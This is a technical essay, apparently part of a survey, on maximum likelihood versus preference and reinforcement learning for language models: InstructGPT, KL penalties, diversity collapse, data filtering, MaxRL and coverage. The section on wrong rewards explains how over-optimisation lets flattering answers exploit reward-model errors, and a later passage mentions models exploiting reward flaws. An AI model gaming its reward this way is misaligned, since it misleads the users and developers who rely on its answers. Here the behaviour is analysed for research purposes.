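Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred InstructGPT to the supervised baseline in 73% of comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning had itself improved on the prompted GPT-3, so part of the gain over GPT-3 came from maximum likelihood training on better examples.

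Likelihood and human preference diverged within a single training run in the supervised stage. The loss on held-out example answers began to rise after one pass through the data, but human ratings and reward scores kept improving. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained for 16 passes and chose the final model by its reward score. The further passes may have made the model more confident, which would raise the loss on answers to which it assigns low probability but also make odd answers rarer.

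Neither experiment shows how much the same effort would have achieved if people had spent it writing examples. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. In the InstructGPT experiment, the feedback-trained model had the baseline's examples plus rankings on 33,000 prompts.

The people who judged InstructGPT also produced its training data, but contractors who had produced none of it preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tasks, including answering questions about a passage and translating French. Mixing in updates that raise the likelihood of the pretraining texts greatly reduced these declines without lowering the preference ratings. The best recipe in the study therefore used maximum likelihood both before and during preference training.

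### Preference training for images

Researchers now train image and video generators in a similar way. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood and reconstruction losses often fail to match what people see, what a caption means or how objects move. They counted 13 papers on reinforcement learning for visual generation from 2019 and 2020, and 77 from the first half of 2025, though these counts don't measure how well the approach works.

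For diffusion models, direct preference optimisation usually replaces the log-likelihood with the denoising error relative to a frozen copy of the model, as Direct Discriminative Optimization does. Other methods treat the denoising steps as a series of choices and reward the finished image. One of them, GRPO, generates several images for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. According to Liang and colleagues, all these methods also keep a KL penalty.

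A reward can directly favour the clear, typical pictures that users otherwise seek through strong guidance, but unusual pictures may again become rarer.

### What happens when the reward is wrong

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it can overrate some answers, and tilting amplifies these mistakes. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers in the earlier example are mediocre but get a reward of 3 because they contain flattery. With β = 0.5, their probability is multiplied by e⁶, or about 403, before rescaling. They make up 43% of the tilted model's answers, while excellent answers fall from 52% to 29%. With β = 1, the flattering answers reach only 10%.

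Stiennon and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they trained models with different penalties against an early version of their reward model. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the predicted preference kept rising while human judges liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward was negatively correlated with human preference. Their final reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 63% of the time.

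A KL penalty limits the damage, but it applies to real improvements as well as exploited mistakes, because both move the model away from the original model, q₀. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a comparison between an explicit penalty and stopping training early. At the same distance from q₀, the penalty produced a higher reward-model score than early stopping did, but no more true reward.

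### Averaging over people who disagree

The reward model ranks the answers to each prompt in a single order, but people often disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues report that two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair of answers were equally contested, about 84% of contractors would prefer one answer and 16% the other. But the contractors presumably agreed about some pairs and were evenly divided over others.

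If half the judges are patients and half are nurses, short and detailed replies may each win half of the comparisons. Both kinds of reply then get the same fitted reward, so training leaves the starting model's proportions of each unchanged. The two groups' preferences could be distinguished only if the data recorded who made each judgement.

An uneven split causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model produces both equally often. The reward difference is log (0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the tilted model gives A odds of

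(0.6/0.4)^(1/β) to 1

With β = 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the population. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that the model's share of majority-preferred outputs can far exceed the majority's share of the population.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, from 25 people per example. Reward models and language models used as judges matched the human ratings less well where the 25 people disagreed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. This is worrying because a single ranking is least appropriate in these cases.

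He and colleagues criticise standard preference training for committing to one average chosen by the developer. Their model instead takes numerical weights in its prompt. In a small simulation, they let a fisherman divide his time between fishing and gathering wood. Training separate models on weighted sums of the two rewards produced solutions dominated by one reward, even when the weights were less extreme. Their method avoids this by also penalising the difference between the requested balance and the one achieved. Users still have to know which weights to ask for, and the rewards are still averages over the people who supplied the judgements.

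### How much variety disappears

Preference training often makes outputs more alike, though the size of the effect is hard to establish. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After preference training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA. Those questions are factual, so a user may want the answers to agree, but the same result would be more troubling for requests to write a story.

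*Artificial Hivemind* studies such requests using 26,000 open-ended prompts. It reports that models repeat themselves and that different models give strikingly similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the strength of this evidence. The original study had no human answers for comparison. Its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which are less alike than any two answers to the same prompt. In the new analysis, the best-known example, in which metaphors about time fell into two groups, did not hold up, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The critique leaves open whether the effect is real.

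Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's outputs more or less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found some models whose outputs were less varied than their target data and others whose outputs were more varied, and additional fine-tuning could bring both closer to the target. We would expect this from a likelihood loss, because its optimum has the same variety as the data. Preference training has no such target, because its optimum depends on the rewards and on β.

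### Whether the objective or the data is to blame

Researchers disagree about why preference training reduces variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the objective itself. They argue that a model that loses variety has often optimised the objective correctly, because the target q* is concentrated. When β is small, small differences in reward have a large effect on the odds of one output over another. With β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies those odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

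GX-Chen and colleagues also consider tasks in which a program checks the answer and gives every correct one the same reward. If the base model finds one correct solution 100 times as often as another, q* keeps that ratio at 100 to 1 for every β, so the objective neither adds nor removes variety among correct answers. Adding β log 100 to the rarer solution's reward would make the two equally probable. They propose a change of this general kind, which rescales rewards so that all high-reward regions receive substantial probability. They report that it improves variety and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules.

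Others disagree about the role of the penalty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* blames it for the loss of variety, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the maximisation of average reward and treats the penalty as a force in the other direction. Splitting the penalty into two parts, as in Huszár's argument for the reverse divergence, helps to reconcile these claims:

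−KL(q||q₀) = H(q) + Σ q(x) log q₀(x)

The entropy H(q) favours variety, and the sum favours outputs that are probable under the starting model q₀. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this identity to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, because every output with a positive probability under q₀ also has one at the optimum. But that probability can be tiny. With the earlier split of 60 to 40 and β = 0.02, answer B would have a probability of about one in 640 million.

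*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives the two parts separate weights, α for the entropy and β for the other part. The optimum is then proportional to q*(x)^(β/α), which amounts to raising the temperature for whole texts instead of single tokens. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, answer A's share falls from 98% to 88%. In a test on generated stories, doubling α relative to β increased variety with much less loss of quality than raising the per-token temperature.

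The main rival explanation concerns the preference data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically favour familiar text, and they report finding this bias in existing preference datasets. More comparisons would not remove it, since even a perfectly estimated reward would contain the same bias. Suppose the judges' liking for familiarity adds a · log q₀(x) to the reward. The optimum becomes proportional to

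q₀(x)^(1 + a/β) × e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is now the reward without the bias. If two answers are equally good and the base model produces them in a ratio of 4 to 1, a bias of a = β turns this into 16 to 1. With a = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the ratio is 4,096 to 1. The bias in the data and the weakness of the penalty therefore multiply each other, and blaming only one of them makes little sense in this setting.

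The training examples can also narrow the output directly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a study in which Hamilton and Mimno traced a language model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

When a program checks the answers, no person compares outputs, so biased judges can't explain a loss of variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses such tasks in a simplified model without a KL penalty and attributes the loss to the training process. Each update raises the score of a correct solution in proportion to how often the model already produces it, so the most common one gains the most. In the limit, that solution takes all the probability, even though all correct solutions earn the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* had already predicted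 that training would drift towards one valid answer.

Several remedies weaken the penalty or change its form so that the model can move further from q₀. *SAGE* (2026) reviews these remedies for tasks with checkable answers. They can raise the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct, but they often make training unstable, lower the accuracy of a single attempt, or lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward. For image generators, *TMPO* replaces reward maximisation with a forward divergence over a group of sampling paths, where each path's target share is proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward. Two paths with equal rewards then have equal target shares, however rarely the original model would have taken one of them. *Verbalized Sampling* leaves the model unchanged and prompts it to state a probability distribution over possible answers. If that restores much of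 the variety, preference training must have made the unusual answers less likely by default without erasing them from the model.

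## Whether better data can replace a different objective

Preference training changes the objective, but a defender of maximum likelihood can reply that changing the data would have been enough. The optimum of maximum likelihood is a copy of the distribution r that the training texts come from, and r could be the tilted distribution that is the target of preference training. On this view, if a model trained on web text gives bad answers, the problem is the text rather than the loss.

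The argument covers every property that depends only on how often a model produces each output, so it doesn't cover the sliders of the two portrait programs, which can differ even when the portraits have the same distribution. It also doesn't show how a developer can get a sample from r.

### Selecting, weighting and labelling text

The most direct way to put preferences into the training data is to have people choose or write the texts, as contractors did for InstructGPT. The preferences then come from the instructions to the writers and from the writers' own judgement. This is too expensive for a pretraining corpus, so the other methods use a program that gives each text a score R.

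*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares several pretraining objectives, including maximum likelihood on filtered data. Filtering keeps a document only if the average score of its sentences or lines exceeds a threshold. The optimal model then matches the original distribution restricted to documents above the threshold.

Reward-weighted likelihood keeps every text but multiplies its loss by e^(R/β). For whole texts, minimising

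−Σ p(x) e^(R(x)/β) log q(x)

gives q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(R(x)/β), which is the tilted distribution of the previous section with the corpus in place of the starting model.

Conditional training also keeps every text. A program puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence or line, depending on its score, and the model learns to predict the marked text with the ordinary loss. Users start their prompts with the good marker. If each marker instead applies to a whole text, the optimal distribution after a good marker is the same as with filtering, but the model can still learn grammar and facts from the texts marked bad.

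Developers can also generate the training data by drawing N answers from an existing model and keeping the one with the highest score. The table shows these methods applied to the earlier example, in which 70% of answers are mediocre (score 0), 25% are fine (score 1) and 5% are excellent (score 2).

| Training data | Mediocre | Fine | Excellent | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70% | 25% | 5% | None |
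| Filtered, score of at least 1 | 0% | 83% | 17% | Scores and threshold |
| Weighted, β = 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 52% | Scores and β |
| Labelled, after the good marker | 0% | 83% | 17% | Scores and threshold |
| Best of 4 | 24% | 57% | 19% | Ranking of 4 answers |
| Best of 16 | 0.3% | 44% | 56% | Ranking of 16 answers |

In each case, a person or a scoring program supplies the preferences, and maximum likelihood then fits the model to the resulting distribution. A developer who serves nurses and one who serves patients would need to score the same corpus differently. Better data can therefore replace a different loss, but developers still have to find out what users want.

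### Labels during pretraining

Korbak and colleagues tested these ideas on language models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored text with a classifier for toxic language, a detector of personal information and a style checker for Python code. As a rough measure of capability, they estimated the forward KL divergence of each model from GPT-3, or from a related model for code.

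Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the average toxicity score of the models' texts from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering produced the best code style, but for code and personal information it reduced capability more than any other method. Reward weighting improved the scores only slightly and still reduced capability a lot, possibly because a few texts dominate the loss. With the weights in the table, estimates from 1,000 answers are about as noisy as estimates from 170 unweighted ones.

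It also helped to use the markers from the start of training. The average score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

One weakness of the evaluation is that the same programs scored the training text and graded the results, so a toxic sentence that the classifier misses counts as non-toxic in both. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that provoke bad output. Most of the models trained with scores were more resistant than the ordinary ones, but after ten rounds the search was still finding prompts that drew worse output from all of them. Toxicity, personal data and code style are also unusually easy for a program to judge one sentence at a time.

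Filtering can also discard useful training text, as Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found for mathematics in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a language model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Models fine-tuned only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those fine-tuned only on the correct ones. When only 512 correct solutions were available, adding five times as many wrong ones raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%, though the larger set also meant more training steps.

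Yu and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly teach a way of working through a problem, which a wrong solution can show almost as well as a correct one. This suggests that a filter can select for a property that matters little and discard useful examples. It doesn't suggest that any bad text would be equally useful, because the wrong solutions came from a capable model and many probably contained a single mistake in otherwise sound work.

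### What selection cannot change

Selection can only make something more frequent if it already occurs. If one document in a million has the wanted quality, selection from a corpus of a billion documents can find only about a thousand of them. Preference training shares this limit, but it can proceed in stages, which a fixed corpus doesn't allow. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are excellent and each round of training fits the selected answers perfectly. Training on the best of 4 answers per question raises the share of excellent ones to 19%. Repeating the process with 4 answers from the new model raises it to 56%, and a third round raises it to 96%. These 12 samples per question have the same effect as choosing the best of 64 at once.

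Ordinary likelihood training also can't use a bad text as an example of what to avoid, so a developer can only leave it out. Conditional training uses bad texts to teach the model what to write after a marker that means "bad". Korbak and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which penalises each token of a bad sentence. It greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on the model's output of personal information or on its code style.

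Curated texts also don't remove the exposure bias described earlier. Training on the best of N samples reduces it, although the samples come from an earlier version of the model.

Finally, a limited model fits good data the same way it fits bad data. Suppose a developer cleans the two-humped data from the earlier example until every value is exactly −3 or 3. The single Gaussian with the highest likelihood is now N(0, 9). The cleaning raises the share of the fitted Gaussian's samples that fall between −1 and 1 from 25% to 26%, even though the cleaned data have no values there.

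### Why reinforcement learning can still help

If better data were always enough, there would seem to be little reason to train a reward model on human judgements and then train a language model on the rewards. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, this two-stage method gives the same result as fitting the language model directly to the judgements by maximum likelihood. The likelihood here is the probability of the recorded judgements under the Bradley–Terry model, so the data are choices between texts rather than the texts themselves.

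Direct preference optimisation maximises this likelihood over language models. Developers can instead maximise it over reward models and then train a language model on the best one. As the previous section showed, each reward function has a language model that is optimal for it. If every reward function available to the developer corresponds to an available language model and vice versa, the two methods search the same functions in different notation, and with exact optimisation they find the same language model.

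Training through a reward model can't add information either. The reward model learns only from the recorded judgements, and drawing more texts from the language model doesn't produce new human judgements. Benechehab, Singer and colleagues consider the extreme case of learning a reward from unlabelled data alone in *From Data to Rewards* (2025). They choose the reward so that the model trained on it gives the data the highest likelihood. For Gaussian data, training on that reward minimises the reverse divergence from the data distribution, so the optimum is again the data distribution.

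Reinforcement learning usually does better than direct training on the judgements. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and varied only the training pairs. The offline models learned from human comparisons through direct preference optimisation. For the online models, they drew 25 summaries of each post from the current model, ranked them with a reward model, and applied the same loss to the best and the worst. The reward model started from the same network and learned from the same human comparisons. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether they used all of the comparisons or only a fraction.

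Several explanations for the online models' advantage failed. A second pass over the human comparisons didn't close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly improved the online models, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the comparisons came from a narrow set of summaries.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so training a good judge may take fewer comparisons than training a good writer. Consistent with this, the reward models predicted held-out human choices better than language models trained on the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the writers that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all writers.

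If this account is right, online training should have no advantage when judging an output is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. The online models gained about one percentage point on summaries of only two words, and nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. To judge by that measure, a network must have learned the reference for every post, so it could generate the reference itself.

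These tests support the account but do not settle it, because two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement of any kind, and all the experiments concern summarisation. The tests also partly support the view that better data can replace a different objective, since the online models improved through different training pairs rather than a different loss. But the language model wrote the texts in those pairs and a reward model ranked them, so no collection of human writing could have supplied them.

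### Fine-tuning with a different loss

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers can keep the examples fixed and change only the loss. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, did this in experiments covering 8 models and 27 benchmarks. If q is the probability that the model gives to the next token of an example, their losses have the form

(1 − q^α)/α

As α approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log q. When α = 1, it is 1 − q, which has the same effect as −q. The table shows some of the results as average percentage scores. The puzzles, which were rare in the models' pretraining data, show words in large letters drawn with keyboard characters.

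| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | −log q | −q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, mathematics | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, medicine | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The gradients explain much of the pattern. With the loss −log q, a training step pushes up the network's raw score for the correct token with a strength of 1 − q. With −q, the strength is q(1 − q). The two strengths are nearly the same for a token with a probability of 0.9 (0.10 and 0.09), but they differ by a factor of 100 for a token with a probability of 0.01 (0.99 and 0.0099).

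Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of the mathematical examples an average probability of 0.81. The tokens it gave low probability were perhaps mostly arbitrary choices of wording or notation, and −log q gives the most weight to copying those tokens. In the puzzles the average probability was about 0.01, so the training signal from −q was only about a hundredth as strong as that from −log q, and the model learned nothing useful. In medicine the average was about 0.5, and neither loss had a clear advantage.

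Li and colleagues confirmed the role of improbable tokens by keeping the ordinary loss but skipping every token to which the model assigned a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.16 this way, slightly higher than with the −q loss. Filtering the data therefore worked as well as changing the loss, although the filter depends on the probabilities the model already assigns.

The losses also have different optima. With unlimited data and α between 0 and 1, the best next-token distribution is proportional to p^(1/(1 − α)), which is the data distribution at a temperature of 1 − α. For the sentence about the capital of Australia, α = 0.5 raises the probability of Canberra from 70% to 91%, and α = 1 raises it to 100%. This is useful if the most common continuation is right, but if Sydney were the most common answer in the corpus, the model would always give that answer. Accuracy tests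 favour concentrated distributions, so lowering the temperature may achieve part of the gain from −q in mathematics.

For single tokens, changing the loss can be equivalent to changing the data. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) show that the gradient of any differentiable token loss equals the gradient of the cross-entropy with some target distribution. If the loss is −q, where q is the probability the model gives the recorded token, the target is a mixture of the recorded token, with weight q, and the model's current predictions, with weight 1 − q. The target probability of the recorded token is then q(2 − q). A token at 0.5 has a target of 0.75, but one at 0.01 has a target of only about 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Xie and colleagues add a teacher model's predictions to the mixture to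 supply the missing correction, and they report better results in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tried.

Yu and colleagues found that the better choice of loss depends on the length of the training solutions as well as familiarity with the subject. They fine-tuned models on mathematical solutions that averaged 426, 1,337 or 9,062 tokens. On the short solutions −q did better, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. On the longest ones its results fell steeply, while models trained with −log q kept improving. The long solutions contain many changes of direction, often introduced by words such as "wait" or "alternatively". These changes are hard to predict, so −q tends to give them little weight even though the rest of the solution depends on them. Two models trained with −q on the long solutions also wrote more than 20,000 tokens on average, compared with about 14,000 and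 13,000 with −log q, perhaps because they had not learned when to stop. Yu and colleagues didn't tune the training settings separately for each loss, so better settings might narrow the gap.

### Maximising the probability of any correct answer

The logarithm may also be less of a problem than the choice of event whose probability is maximised. Fine-tuning on a worked solution maximises the log-probability of that exact text, so a different but equally correct solution adds nothing to the objective. For a problem x with a checkable answer, let s(x) be the total probability of all outputs that reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer maximises the average of s(x). *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, a method that aims to maximise the average of log s(x) instead.

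Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. Raising the success rate on the easy problem to 99% adds 0.09 to the sum of the success rates, while raising it on the hard problem to 2% adds only 0.01. In log-probability, the first change adds 0.10 nats and the second adds 0.69, so the improvement on the hard problem counts for more.

The gradient of log s(x) is the gradient of s(x) divided by s(x), which equals the average gradient of log q over the model's own correct solutions. MaxRL is therefore close to ordinary likelihood training on filtered samples, with new samples at every step and the same total weight for each problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies this average by s(x), so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a hundredth of the weight it has in MaxRL.

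The method needs only a small change to existing programs. For each problem the model writes N solutions, and K of them are correct. The usual update adds up the gradients of the correct solutions and divides by N, whereas MaxRL divides by K. If K is zero, there is no update, so the match with log s(x) is only approximate. The expansion

log s = −(1 − s) − (1 − s)²/2 − (1 − s)³/3 − …

shows how good it is. The term (1 − s)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to the first term alone, and dividing by K with N samples corresponds to the first N terms. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective itself closer to log s(x), instead of only reducing noise. The table gives the weight on the gradient of s(x) for three success rates, including the weight in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

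| Success rate s | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Exact log s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The first test was image classification, where exact maximum likelihood training is possible. With enough samples, MaxRL nearly matched exact maximum likelihood, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress from its low starting point. On a million generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze outperformed RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with 128.

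The largest experiments trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematical problems. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO on four benchmarks. In 7 of 8 cases, it also raised the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, compared with both GRPO and the original model. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO. The chance of at least one success reflects how many problems the model can solve at all. It doesn't show whether the model can produce several solutions to the same problem, and log s(x) doesn't reward doing so.

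MaxRL gives improbable successes a large weight, much as −log q does with improbable tokens, but in mathematics MaxRL's weighting helped and −log q's did harm. This is likely because an unlikely token in a worked solution may be one of many acceptable wordings, whereas a checked answer to a hard problem is usually worth learning.

The method currently works only with rewards that mark an answer as right or wrong. The logarithm may also not be the best choice. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies weights of the form s^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 gives log s(x), and argues that γ = 1 is "not a universal optimum". The best γ depends on how the developer will evaluate the model, how easily training can change the success rate on each problem, and how noisy the updates are.

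Zheng supports this with derivations and stylised examples for a single small update. If one ignores noise and treats the problems as independent, the best weights under his formula match the evaluation measure. When that measure is the average success rate, the weights are equal, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. But MaxRL reached higher average success rates than ordinary reinforcement learning on the mazes after 9,000 steps, so the best weighting for a single step does not reliably indicate the best weighting for a long training run.

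His point about noise is harder to dismiss. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, MaxRL gives that solution the full weight of the problem, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives it a sixteenth. If that solution reached the right number through faulty reasoning, MaxRL reinforces the faulty reasoning 16 times as strongly as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

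## What a low training loss says about later usefulness

MaxRL and the other methods in the last two sections depend on starting from a model that maximum likelihood has already trained. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model that picks tokens at random would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it would never receive a reward for that answer. Likelihood training works from the first step because every token in a real text gives a gradient, however low the probability the model assigns to it.

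The same dependence appears in pretrained models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that rewarded a model only for writing a chosen target string. An unmodified 8-billion-parameter base model learned nothing, but reinforcement learning could succeed after fine-tuning made the string more probable. In a similar test, the base model stalled near 10% exact matches, while a version first fine-tuned on the correct derivation soon reached about 85%.

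*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* adds that, in practice, likelihood training has reliably produced better performance from larger models, more data and more computing power. These reasons make maximum likelihood a sensible first stage, but it doesn't follow that a trained model with a lower loss than another is a better starting point.

### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to get better answers from a trained model without changing it is best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The previous section used this method to make training data, but it can also serve users directly.

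If each attempt is excellent with probability s, the chance of at least one excellent answer is

1 − (1 − s)^N

If 5% of a model's answers are excellent, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of getting at least one excellent answer. If only 0.05% are excellent, the same chance requires about 4,600 attempts. When a program can check the answers, researchers average this probability over problems and call it pass@N, where N is the number of attempts. Pass@N assumes a perfect checker, whereas a flawed reward model might score a flattering answer above an excellent one.

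Pass@N also indicates how much a model can learn from reinforcement learning, because the usual methods learn nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. Suppose training samples 16 answers to each problem. A model with a 5% chance of success per answer on each problem will get at least one correct answer on about 56% of problems, while a model with a 0.05% chance will do so on fewer than 1%.

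### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure of how well a model is prepared for this kind of use. For a response x drawn from the data distribution p, the coverage profile of a model q is

Cov_N = probability that p(x)/q(x) ≥ N

The coverage profile at N is the share of real responses for which the ratio of true probability to model probability is at least N, so lower is better. The forward divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, while the coverage profile describes how the ratio is distributed, so two models with the same divergence can have very different coverage.

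Suppose every response in the data is acceptable. Model A gives each of them one twentieth of its true probability and the remaining probability to unacceptable responses. Model B matches the true probabilities on 70% of prompts, but on the other 30% it makes acceptable responses less likely than they should be by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
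| Cov₁₀ | 100% | 30% |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0% | 30% |
| Prompts solved in 1 attempt | 5% | 70% |
| Prompts solved in 10 attempts | 40% | 70% |
| Prompts solved in 100 attempts | 99% | 70% |

These models have the same loss, but model B is much better for someone who wants one answer, while model A is much better for someone who can check a hundred answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is sufficient and necessary for best-of-N to match the data distribution. If Cov_M is at most one half, best-of-N with 2M log(1/ε) attempts has an average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, within Cov_M + ε of the average for responses from the data. With M = 100 and ε = 0.05, this takes about 600 attempts.

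For the other direction, they construct a task that rewards only the responses whose probability under the model is at most 1/(2N) of their probability in the data. If these responses make up a share c of the data, the model produces one with probability at most c/(2N), so N attempts succeed with probability at most c/2. A single draw from the data succeeds with probability c, so the model falls short by at least c/2, which is half of Cov_2N. This is a worst case, and a real task may reward responses that the model covers well.

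### From a low divergence to good coverage

A low divergence guarantees good coverage, though only weakly. Let c = Cov_N. The underrated responses add at least c log N to the forward divergence. The remaining ones can lower it, but by no more than −(1 − c) log(1 − c), which is at most c. So KL(p||q) ≥ c log N − c, and for N > e

Cov_N ≤ KL(p||q)/log(N/e)

We would expect this kind of guarantee from an objective that penalises omissions heavily. But like Pinsker's inequality, the bound soon becomes useless as texts get longer. At a divergence of 10 nats, N would have to be about 10⁴⁴ to guarantee that Cov_N is at most 10%.

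Chen and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can give good coverage even when the divergence is enormous. Their simplest case has two possible outputs, one of them rare. Suppose the rare output has a true frequency of 1 in 1,000 and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the rare output never appears in the training set. The maximum likelihood model then gives it a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite, so the expected divergence is also infinite. Yet this model leaves only 0.1% of the data uncovered. With 20,000 examples, the estimated frequency is almost always more than half the true frequency, in which case Cov₂ is zero.

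Their main theorem extends this to much richer families of models. Whenever a model underrates a training response by a factor of N, its log-likelihood on that response is at least log N below that of the true distribution. A model that does this on a large share of the data can have the highest likelihood only if it gains as much elsewhere, and overfitting a finite dataset can gain only so much. For n examples, the resulting bound has roughly the form

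Cov_N ≤ (complexity of the family)/(n log N) + (a coarser complexity)/n

up to constants. The first term halves when N rises from 100 to 10,000. The second covers outputs too rare to appear in the training set, as in the two-output example. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the text. By contrast, they construct a family with a single parameter in which any training method that picks a model from the family has, for some data distribution, at least a 25% chance of a divergence of H/(4n) or more, where H is the length. The Hellinger bound of Foster and colleagues also implies coverage that doesn't worsen with length, but that guarantee does not improve as N grows.

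The difference between divergence and coverage shows up in an experiment where small transformers had to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs only one path was valid, and in 5% the right path followed a rule too difficult to learn from the data. The divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, because each hard graph contained more steps to get wrong. Coverage stayed the same, because the hard graphs were always 5% of the total.

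The theorem describes the model with the highest likelihood, which real training may not find. Chen and colleagues prove that when a simplified autoregressive model is trained in a single pass with plain gradient descent, its coverage can worsen in proportion to length. Limiting the size of each update removes this dependence. They speculate that Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models, has a similar benefit.

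### What the guarantee assumes

The data must already contain good responses to the later task. If 10% of the responses in the corpus are correct and Cov_{N/10} is 1%, the shortfall after about N attempts is guaranteed to be at most 10%. If no response is correct, good coverage of the corpus does not help with that task. The theory also treats the corpus as prompts with responses and assumes that the same prompts occur in training and in later use, though Chen and colleagues expect that both conditions can be relaxed.

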